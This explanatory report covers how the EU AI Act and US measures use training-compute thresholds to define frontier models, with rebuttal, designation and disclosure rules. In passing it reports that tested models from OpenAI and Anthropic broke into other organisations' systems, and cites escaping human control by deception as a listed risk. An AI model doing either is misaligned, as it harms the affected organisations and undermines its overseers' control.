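# Rebuttable presumptions and fixed compute triggers in frontier AI regulation

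## Why do AI laws count training compute, and what can a threshold do in law?

Governments that want special rules for the most advanced AI models have to define which models those are. There is no settled test for how dangerous a model is, so lawmakers in the European Union and the United States started from something engineers can count, the number of arithmetic operations used to train the model. The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, uses a threshold of 10^25 operations. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023 and President Trump revoked on taking office, used 10^26. Two later state laws, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, also use 10^26.

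The figures differ in legal force as well as in size. The AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations belongs to its top category, "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", but the company behind the model may contest the presumption. The European Commission, the EU's executive, may also designate a model as belonging to that category, whatever its training compute. In the American measures, the figure alone determines whether a model is covered.

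Under the AI Act, the provider of a covered model (the company that puts it on the EU market) must notify the Commission, evaluate the model, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that since 2 August 2026 the Commission can evaluate models itself, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. Order 14110 imposed lighter duties. Developers had to tell the government about their training plans, describe how they protected the model from theft, and share the results of red-teaming (tests in which people attack a model to find its faults). SB 53 and the RAISE Act also rely mainly on disclosure, requiring the largest developers to publish a safety framework and report serious safety incidents to the state.

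### What the number counts

A current AI model is a very large collection of numbers called parameters. During training, computers run data through the model and adjust the parameters to improve its predictions. This takes multiplications and additions. Each multiplication or addition of numbers with a decimal point is a floating-point operation, or FLOP, and training compute is the total number of these operations used to train the model.

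FLOP here measures an amount of computation, while chip makers quote the speed of their products in FLOP per second. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article from the Institute for Law and AI, a legal research organisation, compares training compute to the distance a car has travelled. A slow chip running for a year can do as much computation as a fast one running for a month, and a compute threshold treats the two alike.

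Developers can estimate the total with a rule of thumb: six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens (the word fragments into which software cuts text). Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, explain where the six comes from. For each token the model first makes a prediction, which costs about two operations per parameter. The computer then works backwards through the model to find out how each parameter should change, and this costs about twice as much again, so four more. Take a model with 100 billion parameters and 17 trillion tokens of training text:

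6 × (100 × 10^9) × (17 × 10^12) = 1.02 × 10^25 FLOP

That model is just over the EU's threshold. If it were trained on 16 trillion tokens instead, the result would be 9.6 × 10^24, just under the threshold.

Many recent models use a "mixture-of-experts" design, in which each token passes through only part of the model. The idle parameters do no arithmetic, so Erben and colleagues count only the active ones. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a technical report on two models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, lists 1.6 trillion parameters for the larger model, V4-Pro, of which 49 billion are active for any one token. With 49 billion parameters in the formula, such a model reaches 10^25 FLOP after about 34 trillion tokens. Using all 1.6 trillion by mistake would lower that figure to about one trillion tokens.

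The other method calculates compute from the hardware by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds they ran, their peak speed, and the share of that peak they achieved. An NVIDIA H100, a common training chip, peaks at close to 10^15 FLOP per second, and according to Erben and colleagues, training runs usually achieve between 20% and 60% of the peak. At 40%, ten thousand H100s would reach 10^25 FLOP in about 29 days.

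Erben and colleagues found that the two methods' estimates differ by a factor of about 1.4 on average. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), providers in the EU may use any method that is, in their best judgement, accurate to within 30%. Differences of this size don't matter for a model ten times above or below the threshold, but they do for the 16-trillion-token model described earlier, whose good-faith estimate of 9.6 × 10^24 is compatible with a true figure of 1.2 × 10^25.

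Whether a model crosses a compute threshold also depends on which operations are counted. Most training compute has traditionally gone into pre-training, the first long run on a broad mass of data. Developers then refine the model with further training, called post-training. The AI Act counts compute cumulatively, including fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, would count only pre-training, partly because re-measuring after every refinement is impractical and partly because, when they wrote, later training added little to the total. Fine-tuning usually added around 1% to the pre-training figure, and about 14% in the largest case they knew of, excluding one small robotics model.

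### Why compute became the usual proxy

Heim and Koessler, then at the Centre for the Governance of AI, made the fullest early case for compute thresholds. Their argument begins with scaling laws, which are empirical findings that a model's "loss", the error in its predictions, falls as the compute used to train it increases. Models with lower loss tend to be more capable, and more capable models can do more harm because people can misuse them for more purposes and more people come to rely on them.

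So compute is a proxy for loss, loss for capability, and capability for risk, and all three proxies are imprecise. The Institute for Law and AI's article gives an example from the development of GPT-3, an early large language model from OpenAI. Early versions scored close to zero on an arithmetic test, and then performance jumped at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. The compute figure alone would not have predicted that jump. Capability may be the least precise of the three proxies, since risk also depends on who wants to misuse a model and how well society can defend itself, and compute measures neither. Heim and Koessler themselves call compute "a very crude proxy" for risk. They were writing partly in answer to Hooker, who had questioned the proxy the same year and warned that compute thresholds could soon be obsolete.

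Laws count training compute mostly because the alternatives are available too late or are too expensive to measure. A developer can estimate compute before training starts, and has good reason to, since it must budget for the chips. Rules such as those on protecting a model from theft can therefore apply while the model is being built. Capabilities can't be tested until there is a model to test, and the number of users is unknown until release. Outsiders can also check compute, because a cloud company knows how many chips a customer rented and for how long without seeing the customer's code or data. The Commission adds in its guidelines that compute combines the size of the model and the amount of training data in one figure, so the law needs one threshold instead of two.

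Training with more compute also costs more. Heim and Koessler estimate that a 10^25 run costs about $7 million and a 10^26 run about $70 million, so the rules don't reach most universities and small firms. These estimates are low because they assume that an H100 rents for $1.80 an hour, which Heim and Koessler call optimistic, and cover only the chips for the final large run, not staff or earlier experiments.

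Heim and Koessler want the threshold to serve as an initial filter that picks out models for closer scrutiny. Evaluations and risk assessments should then determine which safety measures each model needs. Their general principle is that the cruder the measure, the less burdensome and more reversible the duties attached to it should be. American environmental regulators work in a similar way when they first check whether a contaminant's concentration exceeds a set level and carry out a full risk assessment only if it does. Heim and Koessler thought that both Order 14110 and the AI Act mostly followed this principle. The order mainly required reports, and the AI Act, which requires more, lets providers show that their model does not belong in the category.

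They also expected any weakening of the link between compute and risk to be gradual. A year later, Heim and three co-authors found in the Joint Research Centre study that the correlation between pre-training compute and capability "has weakened". The study is external and does not state the Commission's position. Developers had begun to spend more compute outside pre-training. Some models, beginning with OpenAI's o1, reason at length before they reply, and training compute does not include the compute used for that reasoning. Other gains came from post-training. DeepSeek used roughly 20% of the compute for its reasoning model R1 at that stage, and Erben and colleagues admit that a year earlier they would probably not have foreseen such a shift.

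One experiment they cite shows how little compute such gains can take. Researchers fine-tuned a model with 1.3 billion parameters, tiny by current standards, on high-quality artificial examples of school mathematics. Its accuracy on a standard test rose from 45% to 68%, and the fine-tuning used about 2% of the original training compute.

This evidence is limited. The mathematics result comes from a single test, and R1 is a single case. The study notes that small models still seem to lack the flexibility of large ones across different subjects, and the techniques that use less compute still seem to need long pre-training to work well. The study still treats compute as the best proxy available before a model's release, but it would use compute to identify the ten or twenty most advanced models at a given time, not to mark a fixed level of capability. A model's training compute still gives a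 fair idea of whether it is among the largest of its day, but it is a worse guide than it was to what the model can do. This makes it more important what a law allows to happen once the compute figure is known.

### Three ways to use a number in law

The strictest use of a compute threshold is as a bright-line trigger, where exceeding the number is enough to make the rule apply. Speed limits work this way, since a driver who exceeds the limit on an empty road has broken the law even if nobody was in danger. A rebuttable presumption is less strict. The law draws a conclusion from a fact, and the conclusion stands until the affected party disproves it. Many legal systems, for example, presume a person dead after some years of unexplained absence, but the presumption falls if the person turns out to be alive. The loosest use treats the number as one factor among several that an official or a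 judge weighs. The Institute for Law and AI's article suggests, for instance, that a court could consider a model's training compute when deciding whether the developer should have foreseen some harm, even where no statute sets a threshold.

Another of the Institute's papers, *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, explains the difference using necessary and sufficient conditions. A condition is necessary if a model must meet it to be covered, and sufficient if meeting it is enough. The 10^26 test in Order 14110 was both for general-purpose models, while models trained mainly on biological data had a lower figure. Whether the reporting duties applied to a general-purpose model therefore depended only on its training compute, not on how capable or harmless it was. SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act use the same form of test to define a "frontier model".

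The Commission can designate a model below the EU's 10^25 threshold, so crossing it is not necessary for the extra duties to apply. The Institute's paper calls crossing it sufficient, which is roughly right, but it is sufficient only until rebutted. A provider whose model crosses the threshold may argue that the model lacks "high-impact capabilities", the AI Act's term for capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. If the Commission accepts the argument, the extra duties end.

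The EU also makes the loosest use of a compute threshold, since the European Commission treats 10^23 FLOP as only an indication that a model belongs to the much wider category of general-purpose AI. A model trained with ten times that amount is outside the category if it can only transcribe speech, and an unusually versatile model can qualify with less compute. When a provider contests the 10^25 presumption, the Commission will consider how far the model exceeds the threshold. Other things being equal, a provider whose model used 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP can therefore expect to rebut the presumption more easily than one whose model used 9 × 10^25.

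Any compute threshold will cover some models that do not warrant the rules (over-inclusion) and miss some that do (under-inclusion). The legal form of the threshold determines which of these mistakes can be corrected without changing the rule. An over-included model stays covered if crossing the threshold is sufficient for coverage and cannot be rebutted, while an under-included model stays exempt if crossing the threshold is necessary for coverage. The EU design allows both mistakes to be corrected for individual models, over-inclusion by rebuttal and under-inclusion by designation.

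That flexibility creates work for both sides. The provider has to supply evidence, and the Commission has to assess the arguments and give reasons for its decision. Making the argument does not suspend the provider's duties, so even a company with a good case must comply while it waits for an answer.

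## How does the EU's presumption, rebuttal and designation work?

Article 51 of the AI Act defines the category of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, and Article 52 sets out the procedure by which a model enters or leaves it. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) fill in much of the detail that these short articles leave open, including what a provider must show to contest the presumption.

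### Two routes into the category

The European Commission's *Article 51* sets two conditions, and a model needs to meet only one. Point (a) covers a model with high-impact capabilities, "evaluated on the basis of appropriate technical tools and methodologies". Point (b) covers a model that the Commission has decided to treat as equivalent, in capabilities or impact, to those under point (a).

Point (a) is a test of capability and does not mention compute. To apply it directly, the Commission would need a set of tests and a pass mark. When it wrote the guidelines, it still had to specify these through delegated acts, which let it supplement or amend parts of the Act. Article 51(2) uses training compute as a proxy by presuming that a model has high-impact capabilities if its provider used more than 10^25 FLOP to train it. Compute is only evidence that a model meets point (a), and the provider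 can rebut it with better evidence.

Read literally, point (a) also covers a model below 10^25 FLOP that performs as well as the best models. But on the European Commission's reading, a provider must notify it only of a model that triggers the presumption. The presumption has two triggers so far: the compute threshold, and a separate rule for companies that heavily modify a model with high-impact capabilities. Providers don't have to report any other capable model below the threshold, so the Commission has to find such a model itself before it can designate it.

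### A standard that moves with the frontier

The Act defines high-impact capabilities only by comparison with the most advanced models, without a test score or a list of dangerous skills. The European Commission therefore expects the required level to rise as models improve, and it compares a model with the others that exist at the time of notification.

The success of a rebuttal can depend on when the company notifies its model. Suppose a company trains a model with 2 × 10^25 FLOP and its test scores are close to the best in the world. The company has no plausible argument against the presumption. If another company notifies a model with the same compute and scores two years later, when the leading models are far ahead, it has a good argument. The two models are equally useful to someone who wants to misuse them, but only the earlier one is subject to the extra duties.

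A relative standard makes sense if new dangers appear first in the newest models and society has had time to adapt by the time cheaper models catch up. It makes less sense for dangers that remain as other models improve. For example, a model that can help someone make a pathogen does not become harmless because other models have become better at it. The Act's definition of systemic risk is also relative, since it covers only risks "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose AI models. On a strict reading, a harm that ordinary models can also cause is not a systemic risk, however serious it is.

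The Act does not specify how many models count as the most advanced, or whether a model has to match them in every field or only in one, such as programming or biology. The Commission asks only whether the model is "amongst the most advanced models". This leaves the Commission discretion on both questions, but a provider is unlikely to succeed merely by pointing to one better competitor.

### Notification

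The procedure in the European Commission's *Article 52* begins when the provider notifies the Commission, which it must do without delay and at the latest two weeks after the model meets the condition or after "it becomes known that it will be met". The second starting point matters more in practice, because developers reserve their chips long before training ends. The Commission expects providers to estimate the total compute before the large pre-training run starts. If the estimate exceeds 10^25 FLOP, they should notify the Commission within two weeks, which may be before the model exists.

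A provider whose estimate is below the threshold has to keep counting compute during and after training, because the Commission treats anything the provider later does to the model as part of the same model's lifecycle. A model that used 9.6 × 10^24 FLOP in pre-training would reach the 10^25 threshold after another 4 × 10^23 FLOP, about 4% more, which post-training can easily use.

The notification can be brief. It should state the amount of compute to two significant figures (the guidelines give 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP as an example) and describe how the provider estimated it, including any approximations. A provider that does not contest the presumption does not have to attach test results.

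The Commission depends on the provider for these figures, and some critics see this as a weakness. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises an open letter to EU leaders from three civil society groups, which several researchers and two members of the European Parliament also signed. The signatories argue that the Act's most demanding duties rest on providers' own declarations, and that the EU should build the capacity to verify them, including those about compute. Providers do have a reason to notify, because if the Commission learns of a model that should have been notified, it can designate the model anyway and may fine the provider.

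### What a provider can argue

A provider may argue in its notification that its model does not belong in the category. Article 52(2) requires "sufficiently substantiated arguments" that the model, "exceptionally" and "due to its specific characteristics", does not present systemic risks. The European Commission interprets this as allowing two kinds of argument.

A provider can argue that its model lacks high-impact capabilities. The Act ties systemic risk to those capabilities, so a model without them cannot present systemic risk in the legal sense. This is the natural argument for a provider whose model crossed the compute threshold but was trained inefficiently or with modest aims.

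Alternatively, a provider can concede that its model is among the most advanced but argue that it presents no systemic risk. The wording of Article 52(2) fits this argument well, but the Commission rejects its most obvious form, which relies on safeguards the provider has built or plans to build. A company that has trained its model to refuse questions about explosives can cite the refusals as one way of meeting its duties, but they do not take the model out of the category. The Commission reasons that the model still poses the risks, and somebody must continue to assess and mitigate them. The rule also prevents a provider from using its safeguards to escape the duty to maintain them.

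It is unclear which cases this second argument still covers. The European Commission's *General FAQ*, a page of answers about the guidelines, says a model might present no systemic risk "for other reasons" than weak capabilities, but names none. The guidelines also give no example of a characteristic that would make the argument succeed. A provider would probably have a better chance arguing about its model's capabilities.

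The European Commission wants to see what the provider knows about the model's capabilities at the time of notification. This includes results on benchmarks, which are standard tests that developers use to compare models. If the model is unfinished, the provider can submit forecasts, for example from scaling analyses, which extrapolate from the results of smaller training runs. The Commission also strongly advises providers to add anything else that bears on capability:

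- the model's architecture and number of parameters
- the number of training examples, and how the provider selected and processed the data
- the training techniques
- the kinds of input and output, such as text or images
- the tools that the provider expects the model to use, such as a web browser
- the expected context length, meaning how much material the model can take in at once

The reliance on forecasts is a weak point. Under Article 52(2), a provider presents its arguments with the notification, which may be due before training begins, so it may have to argue about scores that nobody can yet measure. A forecast based on the smallest GPT-3 models, for example, would have missed the jump in arithmetic scores at the largest sizes. The Commission could reject many forecasts for this reason, including some that would have proved right. If it is more lenient, it will sometimes accept a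 forecast that proves wrong once the model is trained.

### How high the burden is

The provider bears the burden of proof, as the Commission's guidelines state. Under Article 52(3), the Commission must reject the provider's arguments if they are not sufficiently substantiated and the provider has not been able to demonstrate that the model presents no systemic risks. The Commission does not have to prove that the model is dangerous, or even capable, so the model stays in the category if the evidence is inconclusive.

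It is less clear how strong the provider's evidence has to be, because the Act and the guidelines use different words. Article 52(2) requires the provider to "demonstrate" its point. In the guidelines, the European Commission says it will check whether the provider has presented arguments "manifestly calling into question" the presumption of high-impact capabilities. Calling a presumption into question is less than disproving it, which seems to favour the provider. But "manifestly" suggests that the doubt has to be plain on the evidence, and that a long technical dispute between experts would not be enough.

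Together with "exceptionally" in the Act, this probably means that a provider can rebut the presumption only if the case is clear. A clear case might be a model that used slightly more than 10^25 FLOP and trails the leading models on nearly every benchmark. It would be much harder to rebut the presumption for a model that trails them on half the benchmarks and equals them on the rest. Neither text defines the standard as a probability, such as "more likely than not", and without a published decision it is impossible to tell how strong a case the Commission will require.

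Another reading is that the two texts cover different arguments. The guidelines use the "manifestly" test only for arguments about capability. A provider that concedes high-impact capabilities but disputes the risk may have to meet the Act's plain requirement to demonstrate that no systemic risk exists. Proving that a risk is absent is harder than proving a low test score, which gives providers another reason to contest capability.

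### The decision and its effects

Before rejecting a provider's arguments, the Commission must send the provider a draft decision and give it a chance to respond. The provider also has a right to see its file, subject to the protection of others' business secrets. The Commission must give reasons for its final decision, whether it accepts or rejects the arguments. Article 52 gives the provider two weeks to notify the Commission but sets no deadline for the Commission's answer.

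The extra duties apply while the provider waits for a decision. They begin when the model meets the condition in Article 51(1)(a), which the European Commission says in its FAQ is when the model meets the compute threshold. If the Commission rejects the provider's arguments, the duties have applied since that moment. If it accepts them, the duties end when it informs the provider, and nothing in the guidelines makes this retroactive. If a company's model crosses the threshold in March and the Commission tells the company in September that it accepts its arguments, the company has had six months of duties for a model that did not warrant them. Failing to comply during those months would presumably still be a breach.

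A successful rebuttal is also provisional. The provider must notify the European Commission again if the facts behind the decision change substantially, or if the information behind it proves to have been substantially incomplete, incorrect or misleading. The Commission may then reverse its decision. For example, a provider whose rebuttal succeeded on predicted benchmark scores must report it if the finished model does far better. The Commission can also leave the original decision in place and designate the model separately.

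### Designation below the threshold

The Commission may designate a model on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from the scientific panel. The panel is a body of 60 independent experts that advises the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. The Commission does not have to designate a model after an alert, because Article 52(4) provides only that it "may" do so.

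The Commission has to base its decision on the criteria in the Act's Annex XIII. The compliance firm Prighter, in *Annex XIII*, and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation that works on AI risk, reproduce the text online. The seven criteria are:

- (a) the number of parameters
- (b) the quality or size of the training data, for example in tokens
- (c) the training compute, in FLOP or as indicated by other variables such as the estimated cost, duration or energy use of the training
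- (d) the kinds of input and output, including special types such as biological sequences, and the state-of-the-art thresholds for high-impact capabilities in each kind
- (e) benchmarks and evaluations of the model's capabilities, including how many tasks it can do without additional training, how well it learns new ones, its autonomy and scalability, and the tools it has access to
- (f) whether its reach gives it a high impact on the EU's internal market, which the Act presumes once the model is available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the Union
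- (g) the number of registered end-users

Only point (c) directly concerns compute, and it sets no minimum. The European Commission's *Recital 111*, in the Act's preamble, calls for "an overall assessment" of the criteria, so a low figure on one criterion need not keep the Commission from designating a model that stands out on others. For instance, the Commission could designate a model trained with 4 × 10^24 FLOP under point (e) if it finds that the model matches the leading models on demanding benchmarks. If a provider has not disclosed its compute, the Commission can still apply point (c) by using the cost of the training or the electricity it consumed.

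In an answer about AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks of many steps with little supervision, the European Commission wrote that a model's level of autonomy or its use of tools "can be decisive" for designation. The Commission describes its thinking on agents as preliminary, so this is an indication of policy, not a rule. The emphasis on autonomy fits the events of 2026, when the most alarming incidents involved models that acted on computer systems by themselves.

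The criteria on reach raise the harder question of whether the Commission can designate a model for its impact alone. Article 51(1)(b) refers to capabilities "or an impact" equivalent to those of the most advanced models. If impact alone is enough, the Commission could designate a cheap, mediocre model because half of Europe's companies have built it into their software. But the Act defines systemic risk as a risk specific to high-impact capabilities, which a mediocre model lacks. The Commission's guidelines repeat the wording of Article 51 and do not resolve the conflict. Having 10,000 business users, which is not many for a popular product, establishes only that a model has a high impact on the market through its reach. The Commission still has to weigh the other criteria before it designates the model.

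Annex XIII applies only to general-purpose models, so a model that only designs proteins could not be designated even if it were useful for making toxins. The reference to biological sequences in point (d) matters for a broad model that can also work with such data.

The European Commission also uses designation against providers that break the duty to notify. If the Commission designates a model under Annex XIII, the provider's duties begin when the provider learns of the decision. But if the model had already crossed the compute threshold and the provider failed to report this, the duties apply from the moment the model crossed it, so the provider gains no time by not reporting.

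### Reassessment after six months

The provider of a model designated under Annex XIII can ask the Commission to reassess it once at least six months have passed since the designation. The request must contain "objective, detailed and new reasons" that have arisen since then. Under Article 52(5), the Commission must take the request into account but may decline to reassess the model. If it reassesses the model and keeps the designation, the provider must wait at least another six months before asking again.

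The provider must give new reasons, so it cannot simply repeat its old arguments. If the leading models have improved greatly since the designation, for example, it can argue that its own model, though unchanged, no longer has equivalent capabilities. Its case would be weaker if the Commission had relied on the number of users and that number had grown.

Article 52(5) gives this right only to providers whose models the Commission has designated under Annex XIII. A provider whose model falls under the compute presumption makes its case with the notification, and neither Article 52 nor the guidelines' section on contesting the presumption provides a fixed opportunity to try again when the model is older. This is odd because the standard moves as the frontier advances. The provider of a model designated at 8 × 10^24 FLOP can then formally request reassessment, but the text gives no such right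 to the provider of a presumed model at 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. The Commission might agree to reassess the presumed model, but its provider could not rely on Article 52(5) to insist on it.

### Practice since August 2026

Providers have had to notify the European Commission of qualifying models since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce the rules until a year later. For models already on the market before August 2025, the Commission gives providers until 2 August 2027 to comply. As the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) explains, the Commission can now demand documents and order providers to reduce risks. An implementing regulation has been in force since 10 August 2026. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, it sets out how the Commission selects outside experts to evaluate a model and how a provider can respond to preliminary findings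 before a fine.

The Commission used its powers for the first time in late August, when it sent formal requests for information to AI companies. Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) describes them as a step that comes before any formal investigation. The requests followed disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic over the summer that their models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests.

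Reports differ on who received which questions. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that more than 30 companies received questions about copyright and training data, and that the number that received questions about safety and security is not public. Anews' *EU tech chief says bloc well equipped to fend off rogue AI* (2026), which carries a Reuters interview with the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, gives the same figure for the safety questions. The Act's duties to assess and mitigate systemic risks apply only to models in the top category, so if more than 30 companies had to answer for those duties, that category would cover far more than a handful of leading developers. Mondaq's version is probably the better guide because it is more detailed and explains that so many companies received copyright questions because they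 had not published summaries of their training data.

Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reports that Virkkunen confirmed in October that the recipients of the Commission's requests included OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese firms. By late November, according to Uuk, the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information, including how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed in response. These questions concern how providers carry out their safety duties, which suggests that the Commission already regards the two companies' leading models as in the category and that neither company has removed them by rebuttal.

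As of late November 2026, there was no confirmed case of a provider contesting the presumption or of the Commission designating a model. One website claims that the Commission designated three models in May 2026. The date is possible, since the classification rules applied by then, but the claim is unconfirmed. The European Commission's early August announcement, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), describes the duties for systemic-risk models and the work of the scientific panel but does not mention any designation.

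Article 52(6) should eventually make this easier to check, because it requires the Commission to publish and update a list of the models in the category, subject to the protection of trade secrets. There was no confirmed sign of such a list by late November either. Until one appears, outsiders cannot tell whether providers have accepted the presumption or contested it privately, because Article 52 does not require the Commission to publish its decisions on rebuttals. Even with a complete list, they could not tell whether a missing model's provider had successfully rebutted the presumption or had never notified the Commission.

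## How do the American triggers work, and how fixed are they?

Executive Order 14110, SB 53 and the RAISE Act all use bright-line triggers. Unlike the EU's rules, they don't let developers rebut a model's classification or regulators designate individual models. The order let the Department of Commerce change the threshold for all developers, whereas only the state legislature can do so in California and New York.

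### Executive Order 14110

The order based its definition on risk and used compute as a stopgap. Its text, the Federal Register's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), defines a "dual-use foundation model" as a model that is trained on broad data, has at least tens of billions of parameters and is useful in a wide range of contexts. The model must also perform at a high level on tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, or be easy to modify so that it does. The order's examples are helping non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, automating powerful cyberattacks, and escaping human control by deception. A model with safeguards against misuse still meets the definition, and the European Commission later took the same position on its own category.

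A company cannot easily apply such a definition to a model it has not yet trained. The order therefore required the Secretary of Commerce to set technical conditions for the reporting duties and to update them regularly. Until the Secretary did so, the duties applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA or protein sequences, the threshold was 10^23 operations.

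The interim test did not match the definition. A large general model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations that was very good at breaking into computer systems would have met the definition, but its developer would not have had to report it. In biology the test covered more than the definition, because a model trained mainly on protein sequences has hardly been trained on "broad data" and may have far fewer than ten billion parameters. The order does not explain why the biological threshold was a thousand times lower, but a plausible reason is that biological models are usually much smaller than language models and can be dangerous without being good at anything else.

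The order counted both floating-point operations and integer operations, which use whole numbers. Chips can do some AI arithmetic in whole numbers, so a count limited to floating-point operations, like the AI Act's, could miss part of the work. SB 53 and the RAISE Act adopted the order's wording.

Owners of large computing clusters also had to report them. The interim test covered a cluster in a single data centre with fast internal connections and a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second. Such a cluster would take a million seconds (about 12 days) to perform 10^26 operations at full speed, or about 29 days at 40% of it. The government would therefore have known who could train a covered model within a month, even if they had not told it of any plans.

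### The proposed reporting rule

Commerce first collected the information through a mandatory survey sent out on 26 January 2024. That September, its Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls, proposed a permanent rule (Federal Register, 2024). The proposal kept the threshold at 10^26, although the bureau expected to update it as the technology advanced. The proposal left biological models to a separate survey.

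The rule would have applied to anyone in the United States, and to American companies' foreign branches, if they carried out a training run above the threshold or planned one within six months. They would have had to notify the bureau every quarter and answer its questions within 30 days. A company with nothing more to report would have had to confirm this in each of the next seven quarters. The trigger would have applied whether or not the model met the order's definition of a dual-use foundation model, so by this stage compute had entirely replaced the assessment of risk.

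The bureau's proposal does specify that when a chip multiplies two numbers and adds a third in a single step, as AI chips often do, this counts as two operations. A company that counted it as one would halve its total, for example from 1.5 × 10^26 operations to 7.5 × 10^25. The bureau's method is the usual convention and fits the rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token. SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act include no such instruction and leave developers to follow the convention.

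The proposal was less clear about whether to add up compute from separate stages of training. It applied the threshold to a "training run", which it defined as any process by which a model learns from data, including fine-tuning. A developer might have read this to mean that pre-training and fine-tuning could count as two runs. California and New York later removed this ambiguity by requiring a cumulative count.

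The bureau estimated that zero to 15 companies exceeded the thresholds for models and clusters. It also noted that the compute threshold was higher than the training compute of all or virtually all models then in use. In 2024, the 10^26 threshold would therefore have applied mostly to the next generation of models, and most reports would have concerned plans.

Commerce had not finalized the rule when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. The revocation did not affect the Defense Production Act, the 1950 statute on which the bureau had based the rule. That statute lets the president collect information from industry, and a later president could use it again. Commerce could easily update the order's compute figure because it did not need Congress to do so, but a president could also easily abolish the trigger by revoking the order.

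### SB 1047

California's first attempt at a frontier AI law, Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047, used the same figure in a different way. The bill would have required developers to take precautions against catastrophic harm, and its definition of a covered model changed as it moved through the legislature in 2024.

The May 2024 text covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations. It also covered a model trained with less compute if its developer could reasonably expect it to do as well on common benchmarks as a model trained with 10^26 operations in 2024. This second test would have accounted for improvements in algorithmic efficiency without any new decision by the state. If better methods had let a developer reach the same performance with 10^25 operations, the law would have covered its model.

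However, the May text would have kept 2024 as its standard of comparison, while the EU's standard moves with the frontier. Each year the May text would have covered cheaper models, including some far behind the best of their day. This approach suits a legislature that worries about an absolute level of capability, such as the ability to help with a weapon. It also requires developers to estimate a model's performance before they know whether the law applies.

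The final text dropped the equivalent-performance criterion and required both more than 10^26 operations and a training cost above $100 million. Heim and Koessler estimate that 10^26 operations cost about $70 million, a figure they admit is low. At that rate, a developer would have reached the cost limit only at about 1.4 × 10^26 operations. If computation became cheaper, a model would need more of it to cost $100 million, so the law would cover fewer models of a given size. The final text would have let a state agency revise the compute threshold from 2027, but the cost condition would have remained.

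Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected, among other things, to its focus on the largest and most expensive models, arguing that smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous and that the law could give the public a false sense of security. This objection to the trigger applies less strongly to the May text, which could reach smaller models if they performed well enough but would still have missed a specialised model that did poorly on general benchmarks.

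### SB 53

Newsom signed Wiener's next bill, SB 53, exactly one year after the veto (Mayer Brown, *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements for Developers of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). The law's disclosure duties fit Heim and Koessler's principle that a crude measure should trigger light duties, but they do not address Newsom's point about small models.

AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the act in an online archive of AI laws, contains the definitions that decide coverage:

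- A *foundation model* is an AI model trained on a broad data set, designed for general output and adaptable to a wide range of tasks.
- A *frontier model* is a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations.
- A *frontier developer* is a person who has trained a frontier model, or started to train one, and has used or intends to use that much computing power for it.
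- A *large frontier developer* is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

The act has no separate threshold for biology. A model that only designs proteins is not a foundation model, so the act does not cover it even if its training compute exceeds 10^26 operations.

The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) or other material modification by the developer. A model that used 9 × 10^25 operations in pre-training becomes a frontier model if the developer spends another 2 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning. The act does not prescribe an estimation method or allow a margin of error. It also does not mention the compute used to generate synthetic training data, which the EU counts.

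This cumulative count raises a problem for companies that adapt other people's models. A small company might take a published model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations and fine-tune it for legal work. The result is probably a frontier model, because the original training run counts. But whether the company is a frontier developer depends on the computing power "the person has used, or intends to use". The small company has used very little, so it is probably not a frontier developer and has none of the duties.

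A developer becomes a frontier developer when it starts a training run that it intends to take beyond 10^26 operations, even if it never finishes the run. The wording is slightly awkward because the act defines a frontier model as one that "was trained" with that much compute, which an unfinished model may not have reached. Many duties arise only later. For example, a transparency report is due when the developer releases the model to others. The rules for whistleblowers can matter sooner because they cover catastrophic risks from a frontier developer's foundation models in general. An employee who works on safety can therefore report dangers from an unfinished model, or from one that will never reach 10^26 operations.

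The revenue test determines which duties apply. Every frontier developer must publish a short transparency report with each new frontier model, report critical safety incidents to the California Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and avoid materially false statements about catastrophic risk. Large frontier developers must also publish a safety framework, follow it, and send the state summaries of the risks from their internal use of frontier models.

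The act's civil penalties, of up to $1 million per violation, apply only to large frontier developers. A start-up with $50 million in revenue that trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations has to report a serious incident, but the act sets no penalty for failing to do so. In practice, then, the full trigger combines 10^26 operations with $500 million in revenue.

#### What California left out

The act took its final form from late amendments, which the Assembly made on 5 September 2025, according to the California Legislature's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025), an analysis written for the final vote. An earlier version would have let the state's Attorney General adjust the definition of a covered developer by regulation. The Attorney General also sues for penalties, so the same official would have decided who was covered and then sued those who broke the rules.

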